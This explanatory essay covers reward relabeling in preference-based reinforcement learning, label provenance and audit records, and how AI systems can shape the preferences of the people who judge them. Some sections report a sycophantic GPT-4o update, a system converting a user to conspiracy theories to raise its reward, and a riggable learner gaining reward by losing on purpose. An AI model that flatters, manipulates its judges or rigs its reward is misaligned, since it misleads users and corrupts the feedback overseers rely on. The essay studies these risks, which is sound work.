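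PEBBLE's rewards come from a reward model that keeps changing, so they go out of date in the buffer, unlike a reward such as the points scored in a video game. The agent first explores without any reward, to produce varied behaviour for comparison. A person, or a program standing in for one, then compares pairs of short clips. PEBBLE fits a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the agent on the model's scores. After the judge compares some newer clips, PEBBLE updates the reward model, recalculates the reward of every transition in the buffer, and discards the old rewards.

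### Why mixed rewards mislead the agent

Off-policy algorithms typically learn a value for each action, which includes the rewards it leads to later:

value of an action = reward now + 0.9 × value of the best action at the next step

The 0.9 makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. Engineers choose this number, and it is unrelated to the age of a label.

Suppose a robot arm has two steps to open a drawer. It can bump the drawer, which earns a reward of 0.5 and ends the attempt. Or it can grip the handle, which earns nothing but lets it pull the drawer open at the second step. The first reward model was trained on few examples of open drawers and gives pulling a reward of 0.2. After training on more comparisons, the updated model gives it 1.0. The two models give the same rewards for all other actions.

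If nobody relabels the buffer, the same pull has a reward of 0.2 in some transitions and 1.0 in others. The agent learns one value for pulling, and the average of these rewards fits them best. With three old pulls for every new one, that average is 0.4.

| Rewards stored for pulling | Value of pulling | Value of gripping | Value of bumping | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the old model | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.5 | Bump |
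| Three old for every new one | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.5 | Bump |
| All from the new model | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Grip |

The agent makes the wrong first move, even though the two models agree on the reward for gripping, because the value of gripping depends on the value of pulling. The error is also slow to correct, because gripping has the higher value only when more than about 44% of the stored pulls have the new reward, and an arm that keeps bumping the drawer rarely adds a pull to the buffer. If the team relabels the buffer, all the stored pulls have a reward of 1.0 at once, and the agent can learn to grip the handle from old attempts.

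Rewards can conflict even if the two models rank all behaviour identically. Because scores are meaningful only relative to one another, an update could raise the reward for every step by 0.3 without affecting how well the model predicts comparisons between clips of equal length. In a mixed buffer, a step recorded after the update would then have a reward 0.3 higher than the same step recorded before it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) describe the scale of their learned rewards as arbitrary in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They reset the rewards' average and spread every 100,000 steps because training is very sensitive to the size of rewards.

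Changing how often the agent draws each transition doesn't solve the problem. A common technique, prioritized experience replay, favours transitions that the agent's current values predict badly, but it doesn't change their contents. Once three-quarters of the stored pulls have the new reward, the average reward across all stored pulls is 0.8. The old rewards differ from that average by 0.6 and the new ones by 0.2, so the agent would draw each outdated pull more often than each current one.

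### Tests with and without relabeling

Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested relabeling on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk. They started without relabeling or the initial exploration, then added them one at a time. Relabeling improved performance considerably, which they attributed to the agent coping better with changes in its reward model. Adding the exploration improved it further.

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, ran a narrower test. Their method starts with 50,000 transitions of random movement and gives each a reward of zero, on the assumption that random movement achieves almost nothing. The reward model trains on these zeros before anyone provides feedback. The same transitions go into the replay buffer, where scores from the reward model normally replace the zeros after each update. In one experiment,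 the researchers left the zeros in place throughout, and a simulated walker learning from numerical ratings performed worse than it did with relabeling. They suggest that the zeros introduce an error that persists unless relabeling reduces it over time.

The random transitions made up only about a tenth of the experience in a run of 500,000 steps, and Muslimani and Taylor found that the true rewards for these transitions were close to zero. Small errors in a small part of the buffer may therefore be enough to do harm. But this was a single task, and the zeros were placeholders, not the output of a reward model. The PEBBLE experiment is more direct evidence about rewards that have gone out of date.

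### Relabeling in 2026, and what it costs

Researchers still relabel replay buffers, although a model now often makes the comparisons. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026) train a program to run the traffic lights at a simulated junction, using comparisons from GPT-4.1 nano. They relabel all stored transitions after each update so that a single reward model has scored the whole buffer.

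The buffer can also hold a fixed set of transitions from the start. *PrefMoE* (2026) trains several kinds of reward model on the same human comparisons, uses each to score the same transitions, and then trains an agent on each set of scores. Since the comparisons and transitions don't change, any difference between the agents comes from the reward models.

The main objection to relabeling is the amount of work it takes, which Abdelkareem and colleagues call PEBBLE's main limitation. They describe this as the work of relabeling all the stored "preferences", but PEBBLE relabels rewards. Relabeling preferences would take far more work, because people would have to compare the clips again.

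Relabeling can still take a lot of computation. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) train a simulated robot arm for 100,000 steps. After a warm-up, they update the reward model every 500 steps, 182 times in total, and relabel the buffer each time. This requires about 10 million reward calculations, or roughly 100 for each step the arm took. Their basic pairwise method uses only 728 comparisons from GPT-5.6 Luna in the whole run. They limit the buffer to a fixed number of images, partly to keep the computation for processing rewards from growing indefinitely.

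Ibarz and colleagues avoided relabeling by not storing rewards. Their agents learned Atari games from a buffer of situations and actions, and the current reward model calculated the rewards for each batch as the agent drew it. This didn't necessarily save computation. The agents drew 32 transitions every four steps, so the model made at least 800,000 calculations in the 100,000 steps between its updates. Rescoring the full buffer of a million transitions once per update would have taken about as many. But the design shows that computed rewards don't have to be part of the record, since the program can calculate them whenever the agent needs them.

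### What a team needs to recover an old reward

Relabeling a replay buffer, like regrading answers under new rules, replaces only numbers that a program can calculate again. Whether it can do so depends on what the team has saved. To recover the reward an agent received for an action two years ago, an engineer needs the stored transition, the reward model as it was then, and a record of which version was in use. The record is necessary because a single transition can have had many rewards. One from early in Katkuri and colleagues' training has had 182.

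The reward model includes more than the network's parameters. For the Atari agents, it also includes the numbers used to reset the scale. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) adds two rewards for a simulated robot, one calculated by code that a language model wrote and one by a neural network trained on comparisons of videos. To recompute the reward, an engineer would also need the right version of that code and the rule that limits each part of the reward to between −0.5 and 0.5.

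If the team has lost the old reward model, it can train another on the comparisons that were available when the old one was trained, provided they are dated. The new model will give similar rewards, but reproducing the exact ones would require a saved copy of the original, because training involves chance. Ibarz and colleagues, for instance, added random noise to the images and drew the comparisons in random order.

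The Atari reward model is small enough that, at four bytes per parameter, all 500 or so versions from a run would fit in half a gigabyte. The agent's experience takes up much more space. One small greyscale image for each of the 50 million steps would come to about 350 gigabytes before compression. The buffer held only the latest million steps, along with some permanent demonstrations by a human player. By the end of training, it had dropped 98% of the agent's own experience, and nobody could recalculate the rewards for those steps even with every reward model saved.

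Ibarz and colleagues did keep the comparisons, each with its two clips, for a total of 6,800 in a full run. They discarded only pairs that the annotator called impossible to compare. Most of their annotators were programs that followed the game's score, but they used the same procedure with human contractors.

Comparisons made by a language model are harder to classify. They are computed, so in principle a team could overwrite them and run the model again if it needed the old ones. But GPT-5.6 Luna runs on its owner's servers, and the owner can change or withdraw it. A team without its own copy of the model that made the comparisons should keep them as carefully as human ones.

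### Why human labels are different

Labels from two guidelines can mislead a reward model, much as rewards from two reward models in a replay buffer can mislead an agent. This could happen in the example where annotators stopped favouring answers with a hotline number. That is an argument for overwriting the old human labels, but a team can instead keep them and exclude them from training by date.

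The reason for trusting the newer value also differs. Katkuri and colleagues update their reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, so each version draws on the same evidence as the previous one plus some more, and its scores are usually a better estimate of the same thing. A person's second answer doesn't incorporate the first in this way. It may reflect a change of mind, but the repeated-judgment studies found that it is often just another draw from the same unsettled preference, and that sometimes the annotator was more tired the second time.

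A team also can't recover the original human judgment by asking again, because a person who compares the two clips again will give their current judgment, even if the team shows them the original instructions. A saved reward model, by contrast, gives the same score for the same clip whenever an engineer runs it.

Relabeling a buffer makes its rewards consistent with one another, but their quality still depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model. Abdelkareem and colleagues report that in a benchmark with simulated experts, PEBBLE performed well only when the experts made no errors, and got much worse as their choices became more random. Outdated comparisons could do similar damage. If a city decided to put lower emissions ahead of shorter queues, the traffic program's training data would still include comparisons made under the old priorities. The next update would fit a reward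 model to both old and new comparisons and rescore the whole buffer with it, so the rewards would all come from the same model but none would reflect what the city now wants.

Published experiments give little evidence of how often this happens, because the judges are often programs with fixed standards. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on large language models. Fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the researchers.

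## When the system has influenced the people who judge it

Unlike the programs that stand in for judges in experiments, people can change their standards, and the system they are judging may be one cause. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, and after a year they find candid answers cold. If the developer asks them to judge old comparisons again and overwrites the old labels, flattering answers will win more often. The reward model will then score flattery higher, and the next chatbot will flatter more. The new labels accurately record what people now prefer, but the chatbot helped to create that preference.

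### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Flattery can win approval long before it changes anyone's preferences. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

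The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' feedback, and later called this the wrong decision.

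OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help when people come to regret an answer they first liked, but not if long use has changed what satisfies them.

The update lasted only a few days, so the incident is not evidence that anyone's preferences changed. People may like flattery from the start. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, who rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the sycophantic model again. The paper warns that such ratings encourage developers to train for sycophancy, even though constant validation may erode people's judgment.

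### A model in which preferences can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze what happens when a system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. Reinforcement learning usually describes a task with a single, fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change this state, and each state has its own reward function. The same action can therefore have different rewards under the person's earlier and later standards.

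In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His rewards are:

| Bob's state | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. The total reward depends on when Bob does the judging:

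| Whose judgment counts | Do nothing three times | Show conspiracy theories three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at that step, the first conspiracy theory scores -100 and the next two score 100 each, so changing Bob produces a net gain from the third step on. If his final preferences are used instead, there is a net gain after a single step, because the converted Bob approves of having been converted.

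Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by that standard is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They point out that periodically retraining the reward model may not fix it, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

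In a second example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Many people would say the trainer should nudge Diana but nobody should convert Bob. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the rewards can give both answers, and neither can a rule based only on labels and their dates.

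### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, meaning eight rules about which judgments the system should satisfy:

| Objective | Judgments that count | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him as he started | Can lock people in |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Convert him | Rewards influence that pays off later |
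| Final reward | The person's at the end | Convert him | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have held without the system | Leave him alone | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leave him as he is now | Some influence pays off at once |
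| Privileged | Those of one state chosen as correct | Depends on the state | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every state's, each of which must find the result no worse than inaction | Leave him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Even a system that ignores later preferences can change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that satisfies his initial preferences pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even though he is unhappy.

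Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious for many uses. Their small, invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail with real users.

### How the objectives correspond to old and new labels

Training only on labels from before a chatbot's release resembles the initial-reward objective. Overwriting all old labels with current judgments resembles the final-reward objective. Keeping dated labels, and scoring each answer by the judgments of its own time, resembles real-time reward. Pooling every label mixes judgments from different people and times. Carroll and colleagues compare this mixture to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose. Giving old labels less weight shifts the mixture towards the latest judgments, which people made after the most exposure to the chatbot.

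The match with real-time reward has a particular problem, because that objective adds up rewards from different times. In another of the paper's examples, a person gives inaction a reward of 5 and influence 0 in one state, and 25 and 20 in the other. The person prefers inaction in both states, yet the real-time objective favours influence because influence leads to the state with the higher numbers. Preference labels determine only the gap between two answers, which is 5 in both states, so they can't settle whether the higher numbers mean anything.

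The other matches are loose too. The formal system plans ahead and has an accurate model of how its actions will change the judge. A chatbot in ordinary RLHF is scored on one answer at a time, and during training it doesn't talk to the people who will relabel the data next year. The annotator is often not the user, so training may reward influencing the annotator instead of the user. Carroll and colleagues say ordinary RLHF resembles final reward if each token is a step, because annotators judge after reading the whole answer, and myopic reward if each answer is a step.

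But repeated retraining can have the same effect as planning ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for an idealised recommender system that picks whichever item has the best predicted long-term result, such as the length of a viewing session. Engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on how people responded and redeploy the system. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the policy that explicit long-term planning would produce.

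A developer who repeatedly trained a chatbot on users' satisfaction after a month could therefore unintentionally reward a month of influence. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period can also discourage bad influence. YouTube, for example, reduced clickbait, which attracts clicks but erodes trust over time, by optimising for longer-term engagement. Any benefit from OpenAI's emphasis on long-term satisfaction would depend on whether users notice the harm before they give their ratings.

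### When a system can rig what it learns

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that would prevent a system from steering its own reward. A learning process is unriggable if the system's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it will learn. It is uninfluenceable if facts outside the system's control determine the reward function, so that the system can only discover them. In that case, for any reward function R:

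P(R given what the system has seen) = sum over possible worlds of P(R in that world) × P(that world given what the system has seen)

The system's actions can affect what it observes, and so how confident it is about which world it is in, but they cannot affect which reward function is correct in each world.

In their running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

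| What the parents would answer | Type of process |
|---|---|
| The same career, with either one equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with equal chance, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if asking her lost the child 1 point under either goal, because the child would still get 9 points rather than 1. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss, and which normally gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to get the reward if the other side wins instead. The program is still equally likely to be rewarded for a White win or a Black win, so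 the process is unriggable. But it can now earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

They also describe three instructions that correspond closely to choices about labels. The first tells a system to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, so the system can't affect the message. The second refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, so the system can write the message itself. The third refers to what someone would have written if nobody had turned the system on, so the system again has no control. A snapshot of labels from before release is like the first, and relabeling by current users is like the second. Judgments from people who have never used the chatbot are an attempt to estimate what the third refers to.

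A label can be wrong even if the system could not have influenced it. The false 10s in UltraFeedback, for example, existed before Zephyr was trained on them. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. A team that can correct its labels therefore gives up the guarantee against rigging. That is usually reasonable, because otherwise the team would have to get every standard right in advance.

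### How much chatbots change people's minds

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found very little influence in ordinary use in one field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that quietly argued against the person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks with this version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

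The main reason was that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to hidden persuasion had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for everyone, but 40% never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the instruction affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was about 0.034/0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is still small.

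These results are less reassuring about preferences for kinds of answers. A chatbot may rarely discuss basic income, but every answer has a tone and a length, so users see its style in every conversation. During the first four weeks, before any hidden persuasion, participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. *Tailored to you* (2026) also found that people rated a chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it over successive sessions, regardless of how the researchers had set it up. Neither study measured whether people came to prefer that chatbot's way of answering.

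Experience can quickly change people's preferences about chatbots. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, daily use shifted preferences towards AI, but only when conversations turned personal.

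Opinions can also change without much pressure. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of participants whose chatbot opposed them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced and 33% of those whose chatbot agreed with them. The study had only 83 participants and no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how many would have changed their answers anyway.

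A system can influence annotators' explanations as well as their choices. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites evidence that biased writing assistants change both what people write and what they believe afterwards. Its own study found that writers shifted from recalling ideas to evaluating the assistant's. If annotators use such a tool to explain their labels, their stated reasons are weaker evidence of why they changed their minds.

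### When the change is for the better

One reply is that people often change their minds because they have learned something true, and a developer should not hold them to judgments they made before they knew it. Tutoring and therapy programs are meant to change people. Velez and colleagues also cite nine trials in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, the opposite of what the system did to Bob. A team that rejected every judgment a chatbot had influenced would reject the improved ones too.

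The change Shi and colleagues measured also looks partly like learning. People who had talked to the AI, including those who had originally wanted a human, rated it as more supportive than they had expected. A person can learn in five minutes what a conversation with an AI is like, but not how relying on AI for years would affect their friendships.

A change in people's judgments can be legitimate even if a chatbot caused it. A team could test whether information explains the change. Suppose users of a chatbot come to prefer cautious answers about a medicine after it tells them about a side effect. The team could give the same facts, checked and written by a pharmacist, to people who have not used the chatbot. If their preferences shift as much, the facts are probably a sufficient explanation, and the new labels deserve more weight. If not, something else about the chatbot may have changed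 its users' minds. This test works badly for preferences about tone or warmth, where there may be no fact to check.

### What dated labels and unexposed judges can show

Dated labels can show that preferences changed after a release, but not that the release caused the change, because guidelines, annotators and public opinion may have changed in the same months. A team needs a comparison group to find the cause.

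Suppose a team randomly assigns 1,000 people to use a new chatbot and another 1,000 to go without it. At the start, 55% of each group prefer a flattering answer to a candid one. A year later, 70% of the chatbot group and 60% of the other group prefer the flattering answer.

| Labels used for training | Share preferring flattery | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups at the start | 55% | +0.20 |
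| Unexposed group after a year | 60% | +0.41 |
| Exposed group after a year | 70% | +0.85 |

Of the 15-point rise among the chatbot's users, about 5 points would probably have happened anyway and the other 10 are the effect of using it. With only the users' labels, the team could not separate the two. The standard error of the 10-point difference is about 2 points. With 100 people in each group it would be nearly 7, too large for the team to be confident of any effect.

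The unexposed group doesn't necessarily have better judgment, because its members have not seen whether the chatbot's advice works and may hold mistaken beliefs that a few weeks of use would correct. Training on their labels resembles the natural-shifts objective and shares its weakness of ruling out improvements that come from the chatbot.

People without exposure are also becoming hard to find. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults say they use AI daily. People who avoid it probably differ from users in other ways, so comparing volunteers from each group would not isolate the chatbot's effect. Those who avoid it are also indirectly exposed, because they read text that chatbots wrote and talk to people who use them.

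A more practical comparison is to delay each new version for a random share of users and have both groups judge the same pairs of answers. This would detect influence specific to the new version but miss influence that the old and new versions share. The best remaining evidence of shared influence may be labels that people gave before they had used either version.

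## Keeping a record that can be replayed years later

Labels that people gave before a chatbot influenced them are useful only if someone can still find them and tell them apart from later ones. An auditor in 2029 would need to do the same to find out why a reward model trained in 2024 gave a certain answer a high score.

Reproducing the score is fairly easy. The auditor needs the saved reward model, the exact text it scored and the code that ran it. Explaining the score is harder, because a network's parameters don't show which judgments produced them. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, describe the same difficulty with aircraft. Developers of flight software normally trace every line of code to a requirement, but a neural network's behaviour depends largely on millions of parameters that match no requirement. They propose tracing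 what went into the network instead, including its training code, starting parameters and data. For a reward model the data are people's judgments, so the list is longer:

| What to keep | What an auditor couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|
| The labels as they stood at training | Whether the model learned from a label that someone later corrected |
| The guideline in force for each label | Whether annotators were following an instruction or their own taste |
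| Who the annotators were | Whether labels changed because the workforce changed |
| The training rule | Which stored labels the model learned from, and with what weight |
| The code version, including libraries and random seeds | Whether a retrained model differs because of its labels or its software |

These records also let an auditor test a suspicious batch of labels by retraining the model without it and seeing whether the score falls. Gariel and colleagues removed the randomness from their training, and their software records the versions of all code, data, libraries, processors and drivers at the start of each run. They report that this makes training fully repeatable, though their example used only 724 images. Training on many processors at once is harder to repeat exactly, so the auditor can retrain several times on the original labels and take a change in the score seriously only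 if it exceeds the differences between those runs.

### A minimal label record

Greene (2021), in *Towards a Shared Rubric for Dataset Annotation*, grades the practices of companies that sell annotation. To get the top grade for data delivery, a supplier must provide the annotator's ID and location, the date and time, how long the judgment took, the version of the instructions, and any earlier answers from the same annotator on the same item. A supplier that delivers only merged answers gets the bottom grade. The grades reflect Greene's view of good practice, and the rubric doesn't test whether better records lead to better models.

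The rubric also favours semantic versioning for instructions. In this numbering scheme from software, a change from 1.3 to 1.4 marks a compatible addition, and a change from 1.3 to 2.0 marks a break in compatibility. The scheme suits Tseng and colleagues' distinction between updates and modifications, since everyone would know from a new first number that earlier labels are in doubt.

A preference label needs about ten fields:

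| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Record number | 1 |
| Pair | 4127, which points to the stored prompt and both answers |
| Choice | B |
| Annotator | Code 31 |
| Date judged | 4 March 2024 |
| Date entered | 11 March 2024 |
| Date left | 20 September 2024 |
| Guideline version | 1.2 |
| Record it replaces | None |
| Reason | First label |

The "judged" date is when the person compared the answers. The "entered" and "left" dates are when the team started and stopped treating the record as current. After its "left" date, a record stays in the store, but training runs that use current labels no longer include it. Database designers call a table with both kinds of date bitemporal.

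The date a judgment was made often differs from the date it was delivered. A supplier may deliver March's judgments in May, too late for a model trained in April. A team that had only the judgment dates would wrongly count those labels among the model's training data.

Filling in the date a label was replaced or withdrawn means altering its old record once. A team that never wants to alter a record can omit this field and infer the date from when the replacement was entered. It then needs a separate entry for each label it withdraws without replacing.

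### One label, three events

Suppose pair 4127 contains two answers to someone in crisis. Answer A lists a US hotline number and answer B doesn't. Guideline 1.2 favors answers with resources. In March 2024, annotator 31 chooses A, but a fault in the labeling software records the choice as B. On 30 June 2024, the company exports its labels and trains a reward model on them. In September, an engineer discovers the fault and corrects the label. In February 2026, the company issues guideline 2.0, which discourages hotline numbers, and annotator 58 judges the pair again and chooses B.

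| Record | Choice | Judged | Entered | Left | Guideline | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 4 March 2024 | 11 March 2024 | 20 September 2024 | 1.2 | First label |
| 2 | A | 4 March 2024 | 20 September 2024 | 17 February 2026 | 1.2 | Correction of a software fault |
| 3 | B | 10 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 | | 2.0 | Policy revision |

The correction keeps the original judgment date because annotator 31 made the choice in March and nobody asked for a new judgment. Only the entry date is new. The policy revision did require a new judgment, so both of its dates are new.

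The company's current belief is in the record that has entered and not left. That is record 3, so the company now prefers B.

*What did the 2024 model see?* For an export on date D, the answer is every record that meets this condition:

entered ≤ D, and (left is empty or left > D)

With D set to 30 June 2024, only record 1 qualifies, so the model saw B.

Both queries return B, but for unrelated reasons. The 2024 model learned B from a software fault, and the company prefers B today because of a new policy. A model trained in 2025 would have learned A. The dates also identify the latest record of the March judgment, which shows that annotator 31 preferred A. The 2024 model was therefore trained on a label that was wrong even at the time.

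The table needs both the date judged and the date entered. With only the date judged, records 1 and 2 would share a date, and nobody could tell which one the model was trained on. With only the date entered, the correction would look like a change of mind in September.

D should be the time of the export, not the start of training, because engineers may train on a file that is weeks old. The query finds only what was in the dataset, and training code often filters that further, as Meta's did when it dropped weak preferences for Llama 3. The team should therefore also save the record numbers that the code used, with their weights.

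### Snapshots and content hashes

A team can also save a snapshot of the dataset for each training run and store its cryptographic hash, as with an anchor set, to show later that nobody has altered the snapshot. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters whatever the size of the file, and nobody knows a way to find a second file with the same hash. If the training log contains the hash, an auditor can check in seconds whether a file is the one used to train the model.

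In Gariel and colleagues' system, images never change, annotations have versions, and a dataset is a list of particular annotation versions with their images. They track these lists in Git, which software developers use to record changes to code. Another tool, DVC, keeps the large image files outside Git and identifies them by hash. Two datasets can share images and differ only in their annotations, so a new snapshot doesn't require another copy of the images.

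A hash detects a change but doesn't show what changed, and nobody can rebuild a lost file from it. The hash also changes if someone sorts the rows differently, so the team should fix the row order before hashing. The team should keep the hash in a log that the people who edit the labels can't alter.

Snapshots don't always preserve what overwriting erases. Suppose the company had overwritten pair 4127 at each step and taken snapshots only when it trained models, in June 2024 and March 2026. Both snapshots would show B. Anyone comparing them would conclude that the label had never changed, and would have no reason to suspect that the first model learned from a fault. Nightly snapshots would have recorded the A in between, but not the reasons for either change.

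### How five projects treat old values

Several projects in other fields have had to decide what to do when someone changes an annotation. *EXACT* (Marzahl, Aubreville and colleagues, 2020) presents software for annotating medical images that can save a version of an image set at any time. Each version stores the current annotations, the list of images and an optional description, and researchers can attach trained models and test results to it. That links each model to its labels, which is most of what an auditor wants. Between versions, the software records only who created an annotation and who last edited it, with the times. If three people edit an annotation before anyone saves a version, the record described in the paper shows only the creator and the last editor.

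A version in this system can also lose data later. Deleting an image removes all its annotations, because keeping old copies of images that take up several gigabytes each is impractical. Preference data are mostly text, so a team labeling chatbot answers has less reason to delete items.

Saved versions are of limited use if nobody recorded where the labels came from. Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, propose a medical imaging standard with fields for the annotator, the tool, the date and the reviewer's verdict, and a program that checks whether a dataset complies. They scored four well-known public datasets against their own criteria. The average provenance score was 8%, and two of the four scored zero. When they converted part of one dataset to the new format, they could credit the labels only to a "Radiologist Panel", because the original project had removed the readers' identities and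 adopting a standard later could not recover them.

Muthu and Shalen deliberately set a low minimum, so that sparse records would at least be recognizable as sparse. A file with an annotator's ID and the name of a tool passes even without a date, and the fields they list don't include the guideline version. This minimum would be too low for preference labels, since neither query about pair 4127 works without dates.

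Maurischat, Bešinović and Färber (2026), in *LP Mining with LP2Graph*, come closest to appending. They are collecting mathematical models for rescheduling trains from published papers and labelling them using rules, a classifier and human reviewers. They treat manual corrections as "first-class events, not silent overwrites". Each label record holds the value, its source, a confidence level, and the versions of the classifier, vocabulary and collection in use at the time. A program rebuilds the dataset by replaying the log of human decisions, so nobody has to repeat them. The team can also return to any earlier state if the classifier starts learning from its own mistakes. This is still mostly a design, since they have deferred nearly all the results that would show how well it works.

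A replay repeats any mistakes in the original decisions, so an auditor still needs the stated reasons to judge whether a decision was sound.

In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence*, Bouzinier and Etin (2026) annotated claims in six genetics papers under one protocol, then wrote a more general one that renamed two fields and changed how annotators selected quotations. They left the early annotations unchanged and noted the differences. The old and new field names both remain in the files, and a conversion program treats them as equivalent. When they replaced an annotator's free wording with a standard term, they kept the original wording beside it. They edited AI-written drafts in place, but logged each change and the reviewer's ruling.

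This avoids rewriting old records to fit new conventions, but it makes the conversion program part of the record. Anyone who loses the program has to work out again which old names match which new ones. That would take an afternoon for six papers, but a team with a million labels and ten guideline versions would have to maintain and test the program like any other software.

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends that when a program computes the rewards, engineers log the full text of each output, every component of its reward, and the versions of the reward code and of the parser that extracts the answer. They can then rescore old outputs with new code and still know which code produced the original score. The same applies to the rules and graders that OpenAI uses. Verma's log stores only a hash of each prompt to save space, so the prompts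 themselves must be kept elsewhere. If the volume is too high, Verma suggests logging only a sample of training outputs, so an auditor may find no entry for a particular output.

| Practice | What happens to an old value | What an auditor might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Marzahl and colleagues | Survives if someone saved a version | Edits between versions and the reasons for them |
| Muthu and Shalen | The standard recommends a file listing changes but doesn't require one | The guideline version, and sometimes the date |
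| Maurischat and colleagues | Stays in the log | Which person made a decision, since the label fields give only "human" |
| Bouzinier and Etin | Original wording stays, and a log records edits | A working conversion program |
| Verma | The output stays, so engineers can rescore it | Outputs outside the sample, and the labels behind a learned reward |

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates training data most closely for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to manage the origin and preparation of their data, including annotation, labeling, cleaning and updating. The datasets must be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", which is a reason to correct a wrong label but not to delete the old value.

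Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation that covers the data's provenance and the labeling procedures. Under Article 18, the developer must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The ten-year requirement doesn't apply to the labels themselves, but Article 74 gives regulators access, where they need it, to the datasets used to develop the system. A developer that has overwritten its labels without keeping a snapshot can no longer provide the datasets as they were used. Article 19 separately requires the logs that a system generates while running to be kept for at least six months.

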